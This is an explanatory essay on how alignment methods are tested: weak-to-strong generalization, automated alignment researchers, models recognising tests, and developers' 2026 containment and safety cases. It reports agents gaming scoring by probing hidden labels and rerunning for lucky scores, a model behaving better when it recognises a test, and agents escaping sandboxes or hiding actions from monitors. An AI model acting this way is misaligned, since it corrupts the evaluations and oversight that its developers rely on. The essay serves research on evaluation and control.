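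A good baseline takes skilled work. In an experiment described below, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising competing methods at $150 an hour, for a total cost of up to $33,600. Even so, the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

In a blind test, the people or programs developing a method don't see the test beforehand. In the auditing games, for example, investigators weren't told what was wrong with a model. Once researchers have used scores from a hidden test to choose between methods, they need another hidden test to measure how good the chosen one is.

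Listing differences costs little money, but it narrows what researchers can claim. Burns and colleagues listed them in their 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization. Later work on the same problem shows how a method can meet some of these conditions but not others.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 learned from the answers of a much weaker model. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

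PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model after learning from the weak teacher, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling 90 per cent, the student has closed half the gap between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. In the 2023 results on language tasks, PGR ranged from about 0.5 to nearly 0.8.

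Burns and colleagues named another important difference from the full problem, besides GPT-4's early exposure to human-level text. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes, so it may learn to give the answer its supervisors would give even when it could give a better one. GPT-4 had less opportunity to do this because its supervisor was a small model, whose mistakes may be harder to imitate than people's.

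In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On chatbot preferences, two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

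The agents could submit answers for scoring any number of times, so the test data had partly become practice data. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new kinds of task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

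The researchers then tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4 with one of the agents' methods, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The method they tried corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70 per cent of the time, while the strong model gives A only a 20 per cent chance of being better. Assuming the two make mistakes independently, the chance that A is better is

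(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

so the student should lean towards B. But if the strong model has no opinion and gives A a 50 per cent chance, the answer is 0.7, exactly what the teacher's label already implied. Something like this happened with Sonnet 4, whose preferences between replies were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out those preferences badly, since they only asked the model to pick A or B at once, without reasoning first.

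Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method. According to the full report, the method tested had scored 0.78 on the small models, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tried. The failure is good evidence that gains on small models don't carry over automatically, but weak evidence about the approach as a whole.

Small models can also make a promising method look bad. In the experiment, methods that used reinforcement learning, or that taught the student through examples in its prompt, mostly failed because the models weren't capable enough, so they might work on larger ones. A laboratory that scaled up only the methods that succeeded on small models could discard methods it needs.

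Weak-to-strong research therefore easily meets the condition on baselines, partly meets the condition on new data, and has not met the condition on scale in production. One known difference from frontier use is that calculating PGR requires a strong model trained on correct answers, so nobody could calculate it for work that people can't check.

### Ten failures and larger models

A second study with automated researchers came closer to meeting the conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The models being trained had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt had about half an hour on one processor.

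For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares as the overall score. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't do well by neglecting a benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

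The best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap for flattery and up to 96 per cent for reward hacking, the lowest and highest results. The top-ranked method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains remained when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better on almost every problem in Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In a separate comparison, the results of optimising for a single benchmark did not generalise.

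The winning scores are partly luck. Suppose 150 methods all deserve a score of 50, and random error typically moves each score up or down by 5 points. The highest score will then be about 63 on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human researchers. Because of it, the hidden benchmark and Petri matter more than the leaderboard.

These results support a claim about training procedures because the researchers repeated them on different models. Another experiment in the study, which bears on a single model, had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

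A weaker model had helped to align a stronger one at production scale, which had not been achieved in the April experiment. But the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Petri, previously a blind test, was this time the measure the agent was trying to improve, so the 65 per cent figure was the best of more than 50 attempts to do so. Anthropic also says the researchers didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo.

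### When a test stops measuring its target

A model's test score can improve without any change in how it behaves in real use if it gets better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 per cent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 99 per cent, they will measure 0.08 per cent and may think the successor is ten times safer.

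The clearest known case is still Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers partly suppressed its recognition of tests, its measured misalignment rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. The rate without any recognition could be higher still, unless the suppression itself caused some of the bad behaviour. Either way, the original 0 per cent was not a reason to trust the model.

Researchers can check whether a method has the side effect of making a model more likely to recognize tests. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that made the model more aware of being evaluated or made it refuse harmless requests.

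The people or programs developing a method can also spoil a test. In the April study, one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Methods that relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data passed even the tests on harder questions that were meant to catch them. Anthropic says the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

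By August they were watching more closely, with one monitor reading each method's code before it ran and another checking the agents' full records for cheating afterwards. The second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents often wrote down what they were doing and didn't try hard to hide it.

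Tests can also miss a new kind of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that none of the existing tests had covered, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI found, for example, that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. It reported that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

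### What developers required in 2026

Developers used to check models mainly before release. By 2026 models were capable enough to do damage during training, so some checks had to come earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached Critical, the framework's highest risk level, whether or not the company planned to release it.

In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and its Astra model had shown signs of reaching that level of capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would first use smaller training runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". The smaller runs were stepping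 stones in the strict sense because the company had said which larger run they were for.

OpenAI's precautions included monitoring, which added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Many experiments also stayed paused until the company had moved them to more secure systems. In September, OpenAI said it did not think the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

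Later that month another model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company had cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

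The reported conditions for restarting were thus mostly about containment. Putting containment first is reasonable because developers can test directly whether a model can escape a sandbox, but they have to rely partly on forecasts of how it will behave after more training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access.

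The same post says OpenAI has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and holds a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries, is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For instance, a developer might argue that a model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that the model rarely tries. Reviewers can then ask for the evidence behind each claim.

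Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety arguments, thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably unachievable. It wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The argument covers one system in one environment, so developers have to revise it when either changes.

### Whether present tests can settle future behaviour

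All of this evidence comes from existing systems, but the full problem concerns systems that haven't been built. A method could meet all four conditions on every current model and fail on the next one. Soares predicts something like this in his argument about a sharp left turn. Developers accept part of the objection. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

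OpenAI's answer is to move in small steps and keep testing. This helps if problems grow gradually, because each model is then a fairly good guide to the next. But if a method has a 95 per cent chance of still working after each step, it has only a 60 per cent chance of still working after ten. Frequent testing reduces this risk only if it detects a failure early enough for people to stop. OpenAI did notice the long-running model's new failures early enough, while few people were using it.

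Another reply is that a test can inform a decision without settling whether a method works. A failure on a current model can be stronger evidence against a method than a success would be for it, and a company that also relies on containment doesn't need to be certain of alignment. But containment has failed, at Hugging Face and again in September, which weakens this reply.

Carlsmith would change what has to be shown. He argues that people could first aim for AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then work out how to align a superintelligence with those systems' help. Such systems should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. They are also much closer to today's models, so tests on today's models are better evidence about them than about a superintelligence.

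He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and would use that research to develop ways of checking more conceptual work. He admits that conceptual work is harder to judge, and that human researchers still disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about that step. They argue that many tasks in alignment research lack clear standards for success, so automated researchers could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if none of them tries to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and say their own results may not extend to open-ended research.

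Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train automated researchers to judge work that is hard to verify. On such work, nobody could calculate how much of the performance gap a method had recovered. People would have to rely on how well the method had transferred between tasks they can grade. In the April study, the best method transferred well to mathematics but less well to code, and the method tried on a production model produced no clear improvement.
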